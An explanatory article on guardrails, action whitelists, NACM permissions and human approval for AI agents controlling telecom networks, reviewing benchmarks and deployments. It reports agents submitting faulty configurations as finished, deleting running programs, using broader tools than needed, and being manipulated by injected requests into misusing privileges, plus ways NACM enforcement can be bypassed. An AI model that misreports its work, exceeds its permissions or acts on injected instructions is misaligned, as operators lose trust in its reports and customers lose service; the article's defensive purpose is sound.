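# Guardrails and human approval for AI agents that control telecom and other critical networks

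## What do AI agents do in a telecom network, and why can one command cause an outage?

An agent here is a language model that works in several steps and calls software tools to read information or act on a system. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that retrieve measurements, diagnose incidents, plan configuration changes and carry out limited repairs. Most of this work is reading, which doesn't change the network. A command is any instruction that changes the configuration or state of a live network. Guardrails are rules and checks between the agent and the live network. They sit outside the model and can block, limit or delay a command.

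### The network and its management systems

A mobile phone reaches the network through a cell, the area that one set of radio equipment covers. A base station runs one or more cells, schedules when each phone transmits, and passes traffic to the core. The core is a group of servers that check each subscriber's identity, keep track of where each phone is, and set up calls and data sessions. Routers connect these parts to one another and to the internet. Each router keeps a table of which neighbouring router to use for each destination, and updates it from messages sent by other routers.

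Neighbouring cells usually overlap, so a phone can move from one to the next without losing its connection, which is called a handover, and one cell can often stand in for another. In a valley or at the edge of a network, there may be only one cell.

Staff usually configure this equipment remotely through management systems, which collect alarms and measurements from the devices and send configuration back. Many recent radio networks follow O-RAN, a set of open specifications from an alliance of operators and manufacturers. Its management system is called Service Management and Orchestration (SMO). According to ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026), the SMO manages every radio network function over a single interface, O1, except the radio unit at the antenna, which has its own management interface.

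### How a change reaches a device

Suppose an engineer wants to turn off one cell while a crew works on its mast. She selects the cell in the management system, which turns her request into structured configuration, meaning named fields with permitted values. The fields come from a data model written in YANG, a language for describing the configuration and state of network devices (Bjorklund, 2016, *The YANG 1.1 Data Modeling Language*). For a 5G cell, her request changes only the field "administrativeState", from UNLOCKED to LOCKED. According to *O1 specifics*, a technical page from the O-RAN Software Community (O-RAN SC), UNLOCKED means that the cell is on and LOCKED means that it is off.

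The management system then sends the change to the device, often over the Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF). *Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF)* (Enns, Bjorklund and colleagues, 2011) defines the protocol as an exchange between a client, usually a management application, and a server, usually the device itself. The client logs in over a secure connection under a username, and the device enforces that username's permissions. Every device holds a running configuration, which is the one in force. Many also hold a candidate configuration, a draft that staff can edit without affecting service.

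Enns and colleagues recommend a fixed order of steps for changing one device carefully. The client locks the configuration so that no other program can alter it, and saves a copy of the running version. It loads the change into the candidate configuration and has the device validate it. It then commits the candidate to apply the change, and tests whether the device still works as intended. The client makes the change permanent and releases the lock only after this test. On a device without a candidate configuration, the change goes straight into the running configuration.

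The device's own validation catches values that the data model doesn't permit. In one of the specification's examples, a device refuses a maximum packet size of 25,000 because the permitted range is 256 to 9,192. LOCKED, however, is a permitted value for a cell, so a device that checks only the data model will accept it whatever the consequences for people nearby. The later test could reveal the harm, but the protocol lets whoever makes the change decide what to test.

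### Radio controllers and their time limits

O-RAN adds two controllers to the radio network, and both can run applications from different suppliers. The slower controller sits inside the SMO and runs applications called rApps. The faster one sits closer to the base stations and runs applications called xApps. The base stations still make the quickest decisions.

| Where the decision runs | Typical time for one control loop | Example |
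|---|---|---|
| rApp in the slower controller | 1 second or more | Adjusting handover settings, saving energy |
| xApp in the faster controller | About 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Dividing radio capacity among services |
| Base station | Can be under 10 milliseconds | Choosing which phone transmits next |

Nobody can read a command, look at the map and give a considered answer within a second, so human approval of each command is practical only for rApps and for slower work in the management system. For xApps, people have to set the limits beforehand. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (Sharma, 2026), a design from the equipment maker Ericsson, makes the same division. In the faster controller, the design only compares each command with a stored set of limits and passes any command outside them to the slower controller for fuller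 checks. It searches for suspicious patterns after the commands have taken effect. Sharma acknowledges that this gives less protection than the full procedure.

The slower controller also steers the faster one by sending it policies. An engineer who approves a policy is approving in advance many small decisions that nobody will review individually. According to ETSI, the O-RAN specification makes these policies temporary, which slightly limits the damage they can do. They lapse when the faster controller restarts, whereas configuration sent over O1 can persist.

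Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of language-based decision systems in network control, that a model that answers quickly can still be too slow, because collecting data, waiting in a queue, sending the command and observing its effect all use up the same time budget. Of the 139 groups of papers they reviewed, 50 claimed that their system fitted a control loop or time budget, but only four of those backed the claim with measurements that matched it. In the review's own tests, one system met a ten-second limit on every request when requests came one at a time, but on none when they arrived at about five a second and had to queue. Requiring a person to approve each command can create the same kind of queue.

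### How an agent works through a problem

An agent works in a loop. It reads data, reasons about what the data might mean, calls a tool, and uses the result to choose its next step. The loop ends when the agent reaches an answer, asks a person for a decision, or hits a limit on the number of steps.

In *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN*, Ngo, Ngo and colleagues (2026) ran such a loop on a real 5G test network with two indoor cells. Their rApp used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. They deliberately misconfigured the handover rules so that a robot dog streaming video kept switching between the cells as it walked. In the simplified dialogue they publish, the agent first reads a batch of handover events and judges them abnormal. It then checks the logs and finds that signal differences of less than one decibel are triggering handovers. Next it checks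 the configuration, finds three settings too sensitive, and proposes new values, one of which lengthens the wait before a handover from 100 to 320 milliseconds. It then waits for the operator to type an approval.

The model in this system cannot change the network directly. After approval, separate orchestration software sends the new settings over O1, and it stops the loop after a small number of rounds, such as five. The video became noticeably steadier with the new settings. The team planted the fault and compared one run with the agent to one without, so the result shows that the loop can work but gives little evidence of how often the diagnosis would be right.

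A conventional script could repair the same fault if its author had foreseen it. The author sets the steps and conditions in advance, so colleagues can read every command the script might send before it runs. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so it can handle faults that nobody wrote a procedure for. But staff cannot list its commands beforehand, and a misleading log entry or an outdated manual can change what it does. An operator therefore learns less from testing an agent on last month's incidents than from testing a script on them.

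Bilal and colleagues model the difficulty mathematically. At step *t* the network is in state *x*ₜ, but the agent sees only an observation *o*ₜ that its tools return. It takes an action *a*ₜ, and the probabilities of the next state, *x*ₜ₊₁, depend on both *x*ₜ and *a*ₜ. An agent can reason correctly from *o*ₜ and still choose a harmful action if its tools didn't return the part of *x*ₜ that made the action harmful.

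### Why errors spread

Many wrong commands affect one device and stay there. The large outages come from features of networks that carry a local mistake further.

Routing is one of them, because routers build their tables using information from other routers. A false or missing route on one router can therefore change the tables of routers that nobody reconfigured. Bilal and colleagues cite early research on the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which separate networks use to exchange information about the destinations they can reach. In that research, small policy mistakes had system-wide effects. The order of changes also matters, because a set of updates that is correct once complete can still break connections partway through, when some routers use the new rules and others use the old ones.

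Central control multiplies mistakes more directly. The slower O-RAN controller can apply policies that affect thousands of devices, according to the survey *Understanding O-RAN* (2022). This reach makes central management useful, but it also means that one wrong value can arrive everywhere at once. A change that succeeds on only some devices also causes problems. Enns and colleagues describe changes, such as an update to a private network that spans several routers, that must either succeed on every device or leave every device as it was. They consider a complete guarantee of this across many devices too demanding to be practical, and settle for making the periods in which it can fail fewer and shorter.

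Management traffic often runs over the same network that staff are changing, so a command that breaks routing can also cut the connection an engineer would need to correct it. This happened in the outages at Facebook in 2021 and at the Canadian operator Rogers in 2022. NETCONF has an optional defence against this, called the confirmed commit. The device applies the change but reverts to its earlier configuration unless a second message confirms the change, by default within ten minutes. An engineer who has lost the connection cannot send that message, so the device reverts automatically.

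### The idle cell

A command can also do serious harm even if its effects don't spread. Sharma gives a hypothetical example in which an energy-saving rApp looks for cells it can switch off. It finds one with no traffic and issues a command to deactivate it. The traffic reading is correct and the command is valid, but the cell is the only one that provides emergency service in its area, so switching it off would remove that service immediately.

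Sharma's rApp could run on any kind of model. A language-model agent could do the same thing in the loop described above. It reads the traffic counters, finds a cell with zero traffic, reasons that an unused cell wastes electricity, and proposes to set the cell's state to LOCKED. The counters record only past calls, so they don't show whether people might need the cell for a future emergency call. That information is in a coverage map or a service record that the agent may never have opened.

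Neither of the NETCONF protections would help. LOCKED is a permitted value, and turning off the cell's radio does not necessarily interrupt the management connection, so the client can send its confirmation on time and the change stays. The device would report that the command succeeded. Li and colleagues make the general point that an acknowledgement shows only that a device accepted a command, and that a separate check of the service is needed to show whether the result was right.

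Sharma says the mobile standards have no common step for checking a model's output before other software turns it into a network change. The standard control is a switch that turns off the whole decision function, which would stop the harmless energy savings along with the dangerous one. Sharma's proposed remedy is so far only a design, with no working version or measurements. The gap exists regardless, because the problem in the example can arise from just an accurate counter and an incomplete view of the network.

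### The path from proposal to live network

Operators can place several safeguards between a proposed command and the network. A cautious design would put the idle-cell command through six stages:

1. Permission. The system checks whether the agent may issue this kind of command on this cell at all. An action whitelist, which names the only operations, targets and values open to the agent, might exclude every cell that carries emergency service.
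2. Validation before execution. Software tests the change against rules, models or a simulation. Here it would look for a broken invariant, a property that must hold before, during and after a change, such as "every area keeps emergency coverage".
3. Risk scoring. The system estimates how much harm the command could do, and a command that touches emergency service should score high enough to trigger closer scrutiny.
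4. Human approval. A named person accepts or rejects this specific command, ideally with the coverage map in view as well as the traffic counter.
5. Staged rollout. The change goes to a small part of the network first and widens only if measurements stay healthy.
6. Rollback. The operator or an automatic trigger returns the network to its last known good configuration.

Real systems vary the order of the stages and leave some out. Sharma's design scores a command early and uses the score to decide how much validation the command gets. How often a person has to approve commands depends partly on the autonomy level, which the industry rates from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully autonomous).

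Some stages also protect against a given mistake better than others. Staged rollout would limit the damage if the agent tried to switch off four hundred idle cells, but it offers little protection when the command affects only one. The usual traffic measurements would stay normal because the idle cell had no traffic to lose. Rollback could turn the cell back on within minutes of someone noticing, but it could not recover an emergency call that failed in the meantime, so most of the protection against this command has to come from the first four stages.

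## How much authority do agents have today, and how reliable are they?

In late 2026, most agents in telecom networks read data and recommend actions to staff. A few also execute commands within narrow limits. Agents' test scores have risen, but even the best agents in published network tests still make mistakes often enough to matter on a live network.

### Two scales of authority

TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers, rates network operations on a scale from 0 to 5. The rating applies to a network, or to one kind of work in it such as fault repair, not to a particular agent. The higher levels depend on closed loops, in which software measures the network, decides what to do, acts and measures again without waiting for a person.

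| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Displays alarms and measurements | All analysis, decisions and changes |
| 1, assisted | Runs repetitive tasks that staff have set up in advance | Analysis, decisions and most changes |
| 2, partly autonomous | Runs closed loops for some equipment under fixed conditions | Most analysis and decisions |
| 3, conditionally autonomous | Senses changes and adjusts itself in some parts of the network | Set the goals and share in the decisions |
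| 4, highly autonomous | Predicts problems, decides and acts across several parts of the network | Help set the goals and handle exceptions |
| 5, fully autonomous | Runs every service and every part of the network throughout its life | No routine work |

TM Forum describes a Level 4 network as one that monitors and repairs itself and optimises its performance in real time. TM Forum considers a lack of trust in AI decisions one of the main obstacles to reaching that level.

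An operator can reach a high level by using conventional scripts to execute commands, even if its agents only read data. Bilal and colleagues therefore use a separate four-step scale for agents. They divide an agent's tools into those that read, those that propose and those that execute, and define each step by the tools the agent may use and the conditions it must meet.

| Step | May read | May propose | May execute | Main conditions |
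|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant | Documents, records and measurements | Further searches | Nothing | Cites its sources |
| Analyst | The same, plus the results of diagnostic tools | Likely causes, with evidence | Nothing | Looks for contrary evidence and hands uncertain cases to a person |
| Planner that executes limited changes | The same | Configuration changes, with plans for rollout and rollback | Approved operations only | Passes policy and invariant checks, and stages each change |
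| Closed-loop controller | Live measurements, continuously | Its own next actions | Repeated actions within a narrow set | Has automatic rollback, constant monitoring and regular audits |

The idle cell from the energy-saving example shows how these levels of authority differ. A read-only assistant would report that the cell carried no traffic last week. An analyst would add that the cell is probably wasting electricity. A planner would draft the command that sets the cell to LOCKED, and could send it if the checks allowed. A closed-loop controller would send the command, watch the measurements and move on to the next cell. All four lack the fact about emergency coverage, but at the first two levels an engineer, who may know the valley's emergency coverage needs, still has to decide whether to act.

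Bilal and colleagues offer the conditions as a design template. They don't claim that any deployed system meets all of them.

### What operators run

Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian is one of the clearest examples of an agent system that changes a live network. It went into service in Germany in November 2025 and manages capacity in the mobile radio access network (RAN) around large public events. According to the company's launch statement, it consists of several agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 model. One searches public directories and social media for upcoming events and estimates their size and location. Another checks whether nearby antennas can carry the expected traffic, monitors the network during the event and recommends changes. A third carries out the changes, for example by reallocating resources or adjusting configurations, and records the outcome.

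Deutsche Telekom reported in early 2026 that RAN Guardian triggered more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in its first month. During the Carnival season in February, it identified about 130 large events served by 611 mobile sites and checked all of those sites beforehand. Only five sites, fewer than 1%, reached peak load, and it adjusted those five.

The company also says RAN Guardian has cut the time needed to manage a major event from hours to about a minute. Its launch statement gave a smaller improvement, from roughly an hour to a few minutes. The figures show that the agent acts on a live network, but neither statement includes how many actions made service worse or how often engineers reversed one, so the figures aren't enough to judge how safely it acts.

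Neither statement mentions an approval step either. *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reports that the company wants to keep human approval for critical changes as its networks become more autonomous. Since RAN Guardian starts corrective actions on its own, the company presumably doesn't count a temporary adjustment at a crowded site as critical. On the four-step ladder, the system seems to fall between the planner and the closed-loop controller, because it acts and monitors the result, but only for one kind of situation.

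A second Deutsche Telekom system, MINDR, is meant to have a much wider reach, diagnosing and repairing faults across the radio network, the core and the transport links between them. It was not yet in production when the company presented it in early 2026, and the first releases were due later that year.

The Indonesian operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison uses agents to manage faults in the parts of its network where 80% of its incidents occur. TM Forum lists the automated steps, which start with monitoring, include root-cause analysis and end with dispatching a task. This is closer to an analyst's work than to a closed loop, although an Indosat executive calls the project a blueprint for Level 4. Indosat reports a 20% improvement in repair times, 19% fewer incidents and 10% more revenue per user. TM Forum's account includes no comparison with similar areas that had no agents, so it is unclear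 how much of the improvement came from the agents.

Telecompaper's *Telefonica Deutschland joins Blue Planet for concept trial of agentic 5G slicing* describes a completed proof of concept in which AI agents drew up 5G slices, which are virtual networks with their own capacity and settings on shared equipment. Telefónica Deutschland worked on it with Blue Planet, a software business of the equipment maker Ciena.

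Large cloud companies also use agents on their networks, mainly for diagnosis. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) cites BiAn, an Alibaba Cloud system that located the faulty device with 95.5% accuracy across 357 incidents. Meta's Confucius covers network management more broadly and, according to Bilal and colleagues, ties critical operations to validation steps. Neither company has released the data behind its evaluation, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

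*Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) finds much the same pattern across the industry. Operators are deploying agents to analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, and see agents that carry out actions without human involvement as a longer-term ambition.

### What the published research covers

Bilal and colleagues examined whether safeguards keep pace with the authority given to agents. They searched 16 groups of sources, including research databases, publishers and standards bodies, for work published between January 2020 and 28 August 2026. They also included older research that current methods depend on.

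The search produced 4,886 records, or 2,914 without duplicates. The team narrowed these to 595 by title and abstract, obtained 585 in full, and kept 191. Six of those are other surveys used only for comparison, which leaves 185 records as evidence.

Only 28 of the 185 sources test a language model on network or IT operations. Another 95 study operational methods that don't require a language model, such as programs that verify router configurations. The remaining 62 come from other fields or are standards and official guidance. Evidence that a configuration checker works is useful, but it doesn't show that an agent has ever operated safely with one checking its changes.

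The 28 language-model records consist of 13 operational systems, eight benchmarks, four frameworks or models, and three safety evaluations. The 13 systems comprise one assistant and seven analysts, which are all read-only, and five planners, which can make limited changes. Six of the eight read-only systems have evidence from real operations. Only one of the five planners does, and the other four ran in testbeds, sandboxes or similar controlled settings.

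No planner was tested on the complete chain from proposal to independent checking, execution and rollback, and none of the 13 systems showed broad closed-loop control with independent evidence of its safety. There is therefore less evidence about agents that have the power to cause an outage.

The review has some weaknesses. No second person independently screened and classified the records, and the team registered no protocol in advance. The review also acknowledges that companies describe some of their systems only in engineering reports or product documents, or not at all. A review like this could easily miss a system known mainly from press releases, such as RAN Guardian. Some operators may therefore run closed loops that the review did not cover, but there is no independent public evidence of how well those loops work.

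### How well agents diagnose faults

An agent that misunderstands a fault will probably propose the wrong repair. *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025), one of the best-known tests of fault diagnosis, uses 102 realistic scenarios from IT operations rather than telecoms. Agents built on the strongest models of the time resolved 11.4% of the site-reliability scenarios, which concern keeping online services running, and 25.2% of those on security and compliance.

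Current scores come from *ITBench-AA* (2026), a different version of the test that the model-testing company Artificial Analysis developed with IBM. It contains 59 incidents on Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many servers. The agent receives a snapshot of logs, alerts and settings, and must name the components that caused the incident. If it misses any cause, it scores zero for that attempt. Otherwise, its score is the share of its answers that were correct. For example, if an incident has two causes and the agent names four components, including both causes, it scores 50%.

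Claude Opus 4.7 led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* with 47% when the test launched in May 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol now leads with 56.2%. Agents have improved since 2025, but the rise from 11.4% to 56.2% doesn't measure that improvement, because the original test graded agents on resolving scenarios and the new one grades them on diagnosing problems from files. Agents in the new test don't change anything, so their scores don't show whether their repairs would be safe.

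Longer investigations did not reliably improve the answers. At launch, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis found that models that investigated too long tended to list symptoms as causes. A system that repaired every component on such a list would make changes to healthy equipment.

Wang and colleagues built NIKA, a set of 640 incidents covering 54 kinds of fault in data-centre, campus and internet-provider networks. The incidents run on emulated networks, where software reproduces the behaviour of the devices and no customers depend on the result. An agent has to detect a problem, locate the faulty component and identify the cause. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS. The larger models were better at detecting problems, but they still struggled to locate the fault and identify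 its cause.

This looks much worse than BiAn's 95.5%, but the two results are hard to compare because Alibaba's engineers designed BiAn for their own network, while NIKA tests general models on unfamiliar networks. An operator that buys a general-purpose agent can probably expect early performance closer to NIKA's results.

### How well agents make changes

In two other benchmarks, agents execute commands on emulated networks. *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) scores safety separately from the outcome. Its tasks involve planning data-centre capacity, repairing routing faults, and correcting the rules that decide which programs may communicate with each other.

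A run counts as correct if the final state of the network matches the intended one. It counts as safe only if the network satisfies a set of constraints *C* after every step. If *s*ₜ is the state after step *t* of *T*, the safety score is

safe = 1 if *s*ₜ satisfies *C* for every *t* from 1 to *T*, and 0 otherwise.

An agent can repair a network correctly and still be unsafe, for example if it cuts a working connection during the repair and restores it at the end. A test that checks only the final state would give that agent a full score.

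The five agents used GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-72B. They averaged 24% correct, and the best scored below 60%. Those models are now old, so the failures are more informative than the scores. One agent deleted a running program, which interrupted service immediately, and another broke working connections by assigning wrong addresses. Some agents were unsafe because they acted too readily, and the safety of others was largely due to their failure to act.

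The size of the test also mattered. Two agents had similar safety rates on 150 tasks, but one was noticeably less safe on 2,000. Zhou and colleagues can generate as many new tasks as they need, which makes such differences easier to find. They warn that good performance on an emulator does not mean an agent is ready for a real network, where measurements are noisier and some dependencies are hidden.

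Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *NetConfArena*, using the command languages of commercial routers. Within 20 turns, the agents could read configurations, apply commands, run diagnostic checks, wait, and submit the finished work. Hidden tests then checked how the network behaved. The team ran four models on 480 tasks, each with and without extended reasoning, for 3,840 runs.

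The best agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro without extended reasoning, passed 85.2% of the tasks. The published figures allow a closer look at how its runs ended:

| How the run ended | Network passed every test | Network failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent submitted the work as finished | 73.1% | 3.3% |
| The agent ran out of turns | 12.1% | 11.4% |

When an agent runs out of turns, the operator knows that the work is unfinished, but someone still has to find and remove any commands already on the routers. The 3.3% in the top row are more dangerous because the agent presents a faulty configuration as a finished job. IBM and UC Berkeley call this problem "hallucinating success" and include it in a list of failure types that they applied to 310 ITBench runs.

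With extended reasoning switched on, the same DeepSeek model submitted a faulty configuration about three times as often, in 9.8% of runs. In another 7.9%, it submitted without attempting any configuration. Liu and colleagues traced these early submissions to runs in which the model sent several actions at once, received an error message and gave up. Operators can't assume that test results from one setting hold under another.

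Model size mattered even more. Qwen3-8B, which is small enough for an operator to run on its own equipment, passed fewer than 10% of the tasks under either setting. The DeepSeek agents used more than half their actions to check the state of the network, while Qwen3-8B used a much larger share of its actions to issue changes. Liu and colleagues tested only Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

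The hidden tests check for unwanted behaviour only where the task explicitly forbids it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a configuration could pass every test and still break connections elsewhere or announce routes to the wrong networks. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, calls this kind of outcome a harmful success, meaning that the agent completes a harmless task but causes unintended damage in the process. Users can miss the damage because the task appears to have succeeded. Switching off the idle cell would be a harmful success, since the agent would achieve its goal of saving electricity.

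Unsafe actions are also common in more general tests. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports that agents without added safeguards made unsafe tool calls in 10.6% of cases, and in 21.5% of those involving system administration. The tests did not involve telecom equipment, so these rates may not apply to telecom networks.

### Why a high success rate can still be unacceptable

A success rate has to be read together with the number of changes an agent makes. The expected number of harmful changes per month is

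*H* = *N* × *p* × *h* × (1 − *s*),

where *N* is the number of changes per month, *p* is the share that the agent gets wrong but submits as finished, *h* is the share of those that would harm service, and *s* is the share of harmful changes that the safeguards stop.

Wang and colleagues cite reports that large providers resolve more than 200 incidents a week by hand. Suppose an agent handled 200 of these incidents a week, or about 867 a month, and made one change for each. If it matched the best agent in NetConfArena, *p* would be 3.3%, and it would submit about 29 faulty changes a month as finished. If there were no safeguards and one in ten of those faulty changes harmed service, the operator would have about three harmful changes a month.

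One in ten is only an assumption, because NetConfArena does not measure how many faulty configurations would hurt customers. If one in a hundred did, the operator would suffer a harmful change every three or four months. Runs that hit the turn limit would also leave half-finished work.

Suppose the operator will accept one harmful change a year. Under the original assumption, the safeguards would have to stop about 97% of harmful changes. Without safeguards, the agent would have to improve from one harmful change in about 300 to one in about 10,400. Bilal and colleagues write this kind of limit as Pr(*V* = 1) ≤ *ε*, where *V* = 1 means a command violates a policy or an invariant. If every harmful change is such a violation, *ε* in this example is about 0.01%.

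Confirming such a low rate takes many test runs. If an agent makes *n* independent changes and none is harmful, the true rate of harm is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, by a standard statistical rule. To show a rate below one in 10,400, the operator would need about 31,000 harmless runs in a row, on tasks that resemble the real work. Liu and colleagues gave each agent 480 runs. If all of RAN Guardian's first 100 or so actions were harmless, its true harm rate could still be as high as 3%.

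The monthly average can also mislead. Copies of an agent share the same model and often the same manuals, so one misunderstanding can produce the same wrong command at every similar site on the same night. The formula also counts a badly tuned cell and a failed national core as one harmful change each. An agent with an excellent average could still bring down a whole network if it has access to the few commands that can do so, so the operator has to decide on access to those commands separately.

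## Which commands should an agent be able to issue at all?

An operator can use an action whitelist to keep an agent from issuing the most dangerous commands. The whitelist applies least privilege, an old rule of computer security that gives each program only the authority its job requires.

### The layers of a whitelist

Suppose the energy-saving agent works on a base station with four cells. Cells 1, 2 and 3 overlap with neighbouring cells, while cell 4 is the only one that reaches a nearby valley. A whitelist for this agent could have six layers, and a command would have to pass all of them:

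| Layer | What the agent may use | Example of a refused request |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Read traffic counters, set a cell's state | Open a command line on the base station |
| Operation | Update an existing setting | Delete a cell's configuration |
| Device | Cells 1, 2 and 3 | Switch off cell 4 |
| Parameter | The field "administrativeState" | Change the transmit power |
| Value | LOCKED from 1 to 5 a.m., UNLOCKED at any time | LOCKED at noon |
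| Rate | Two shutdowns an hour | A third shutdown in the same hour |

A list that restricts only which tools an agent has leaves the individual calls it makes with them unrestricted. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common software frameworks for building agents and found that they let a developer choose an agent's tools but don't check each call by default. Without that check, an agent that is allowed to set a cell's state could switch off cell 4.

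*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, also recommends limiting how much data a tool returns and the permissions an agent passes to other agents. The second limit matters in a system such as RAN Guardian, where the agent that searches for events doesn't need to adjust antennas and shouldn't gain that ability by handing a task to the agent that adjusts them.

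The lower layers need rules about the contents of each call. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks the tool's name and every argument against a set of rules. A rule can require an exact value or a pattern, and the system blocks any call that matches no rule. Ordinary code does the checking, so the model can't change the result through persuasion.

### Open shells and typed tools

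Software can apply these layers only if it can determine what a call will do. This is difficult in a shell, the text interface where an engineer types commands. An agent could write the same change in many ways, join several commands or put them in a script, and a filter that searches for forbidden words will miss some of these.

A typed tool accepts only named fields, each with a fixed kind of value. The energy-saving agent's tool might take a cell number, a state and an end time. The agent couldn't use it to change the transmit power, because it has no field for that. Bilal and colleagues recommend narrow tools like this and advise against broad shell access as the default.

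*MCP-Diag* (Lodha, Panchal and Kulkarni, 2026) compared typed tools with shell access on a diagnostic task. Its system uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It runs ordinary network utilities and converts their output into structured fields before the model sees it. In 500 trials, Google's Gemma 3 27B model had to trace the route to a website and report the third router. It was right every time with the typed tools and failed twice (0.4%) with the shell. The typed layer added about 0.3 seconds to a 34-second task and used 3.7 times as much text per turn.

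Two failures in 500 is too little evidence for a strong claim about accuracy. The test also involved no configuration changes, and the team switched off the human approval step to measure speed. The test shows that typed tools add little delay, but the argument for their safety depends mainly on the commands they cannot express.

### How a device checks permissions

Network devices already have a standard way to enforce part of a whitelist. *Network Configuration Access Control Model* (Bierman and Bjorklund, 2018) defines the NETCONF Access Control Model (NACM), which runs on the device. NACM looks up the logged-in user's groups, each of which has a list of rules.

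A rule permits or denies one or more of five types of access: creating, reading, updating and deleting data, and executing an operation such as a commit. It can apply to a whole data model, one protocol operation, one branch or field of the configuration, or one type of notification. The device checks the rules in order and applies the first one that matches.

If no rule matches, the device applies its defaults. The standard defaults permit reading and most operations but refuse writing. They also refuse a few dangerous operations, such as deleting an entire stored configuration or ending another user's session.

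For the energy-saving agent, an operator could create a group with the agent's account as its only member, and give it these rules:

1. Deny any change to cell 4.
2. Permit updates to the field "administrativeState" on cells 1, 2 and 3.
3. Deny all other creation, updating and deletion.
4. Permit the operations that read, edit, validate and commit the configuration.
5. Deny all other operations.

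In the real syntax, each rule names a single path or operation, so rules 2 and 4 would each become several. Rule 3 would protect cell 4 even without rule 1, but rule 1 keeps it protected if someone later widens rule 2 to cover every cell, because the device would reach the denial for cell 4 first. Without rule 5, the defaults would let the agent run almost any operation that the manufacturer had built into the device, possibly including a restart.

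NACM can't express the whole whitelist, because its rules can't specify a value, a time of day or a count. For example, a rule can let the agent change a cell's state, but it can't permit UNLOCKED and refuse LOCKED. The typed tool or a gateway in front of the device has to enforce those limits. The device's NACM rules still provide a second barrier if the agent finds a way around the tool.

There are other ways to bypass the rules. A permitted change can cause the device to create or delete related settings automatically, and NACM requires no permission for these side effects. A single switch turns off all enforcement. Some devices also offer an emergency recovery session, which ignores every rule so that staff can repair faulty ones. An agent should not have access to the switch or the recovery session.

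### Separate identities for proposing and executing

The rules above let one account both draft a change and commit it. It is safer to have the model only write a proposal that names the cell, the field, the new value and the reason. A separate program, the executor, then checks the proposal and commits it under its own username and password. The agent never holds those credentials, so an attacker who took control of the agent could file bad proposals but couldn't apply them. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) bases its design for autonomous networks on this separation. The handover agent described earlier follows the same pattern, with orchestration software sending the approved settings.

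NACM can support the split on devices that have a candidate (draft) configuration. The operator lets the agent edit the draft but reserves the commit operation for the executor. When the executor commits, the device checks that the executor may change each setting the commit would alter. This doesn't work on a device that also accepts direct edits to the running configuration, because NACM applies the same rules to both configurations. An agent allowed to edit the draft could then make the same changes directly to the running configuration.

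An executor can also be tricked into misusing its own authority, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent only to summarise invoices. The agent finds a payment request in an inbox message and passes it to a second agent that handles finance. The payment service pays because the credentials are valid. In a telecom network, the device would likewise receive only the executor's name. An executor that serves ten agents needs the permissions of all ten, so it has to check each proposal against the proposing agent's list. Giving each job its own executor account is simpler, and it limits the damage if that check fails.

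In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built a strict version of this separation for a team of agents that pays a firm's suppliers. The agents run on seL4, a small operating-system core whose code has a machine-checked mathematical proof. One agent can reach only the function that approves payments, and another only the function that makes them, so neither can complete a payment alone. The core also identifies the calling agent to each tool, and the agent can't alter that information.

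Alhindi points out that the approving agent could still approve a false invoice, and no permission check would detect it. Splitting the job between two identities helps most when the second uses different evidence. If the energy-saving agent and its executor both looked only at traffic counters, both would accept the shutdown of cell 4.

### Who decides what counts as a change

Many systems let an agent read freely but apply stricter checks when it tries to change something. The software around the agent has to decide which commands are reads and which are changes, because a mistaken or manipulated model could label a shutdown a "status query" and avoid the stricter checks.

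NACM shows how software can do this without interpreting the agent's intentions. For RESTCONF, a web-based relative of NETCONF, a fixed table maps each type of request to a type of access, so a DELETE request always needs delete permission. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies a similar method to coding agents. Its system labels each tool in advance as reading, writing or executing, with the shell labelled as executing. It also limits the agent's authority for the whole task before the agent sees any files or tool output that might mislead it.

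The labels have to reflect what a call does to the network. Locking a configuration changes no settings, but it stops engineers from editing the configuration until the lock is released. Lodha and colleagues warn that an agent stuck in a loop could start thousands of diagnostic probes at once and overload the service it was examining. Read-only tools may therefore also need rate limits.

Tests of agents that manage their own privileges support setting those privileges outside the model. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models in two agent designs, with 500 attacks on each combination. On average, the attacks succeeded 91% of the time against agents that chose one step at a time and 79% of the time against agents that planned first. The attacks were carefully crafted, so these figures don't predict how often an agent would misuse its privileges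 in ordinary work.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary requests instead. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios offered three narrow tools and three broad ones, and any of the six could complete the task. Six of the eleven models used a broad tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%. Infrastructure tasks had some of the highest rates, including 46% for DeepSeek-v3.2.

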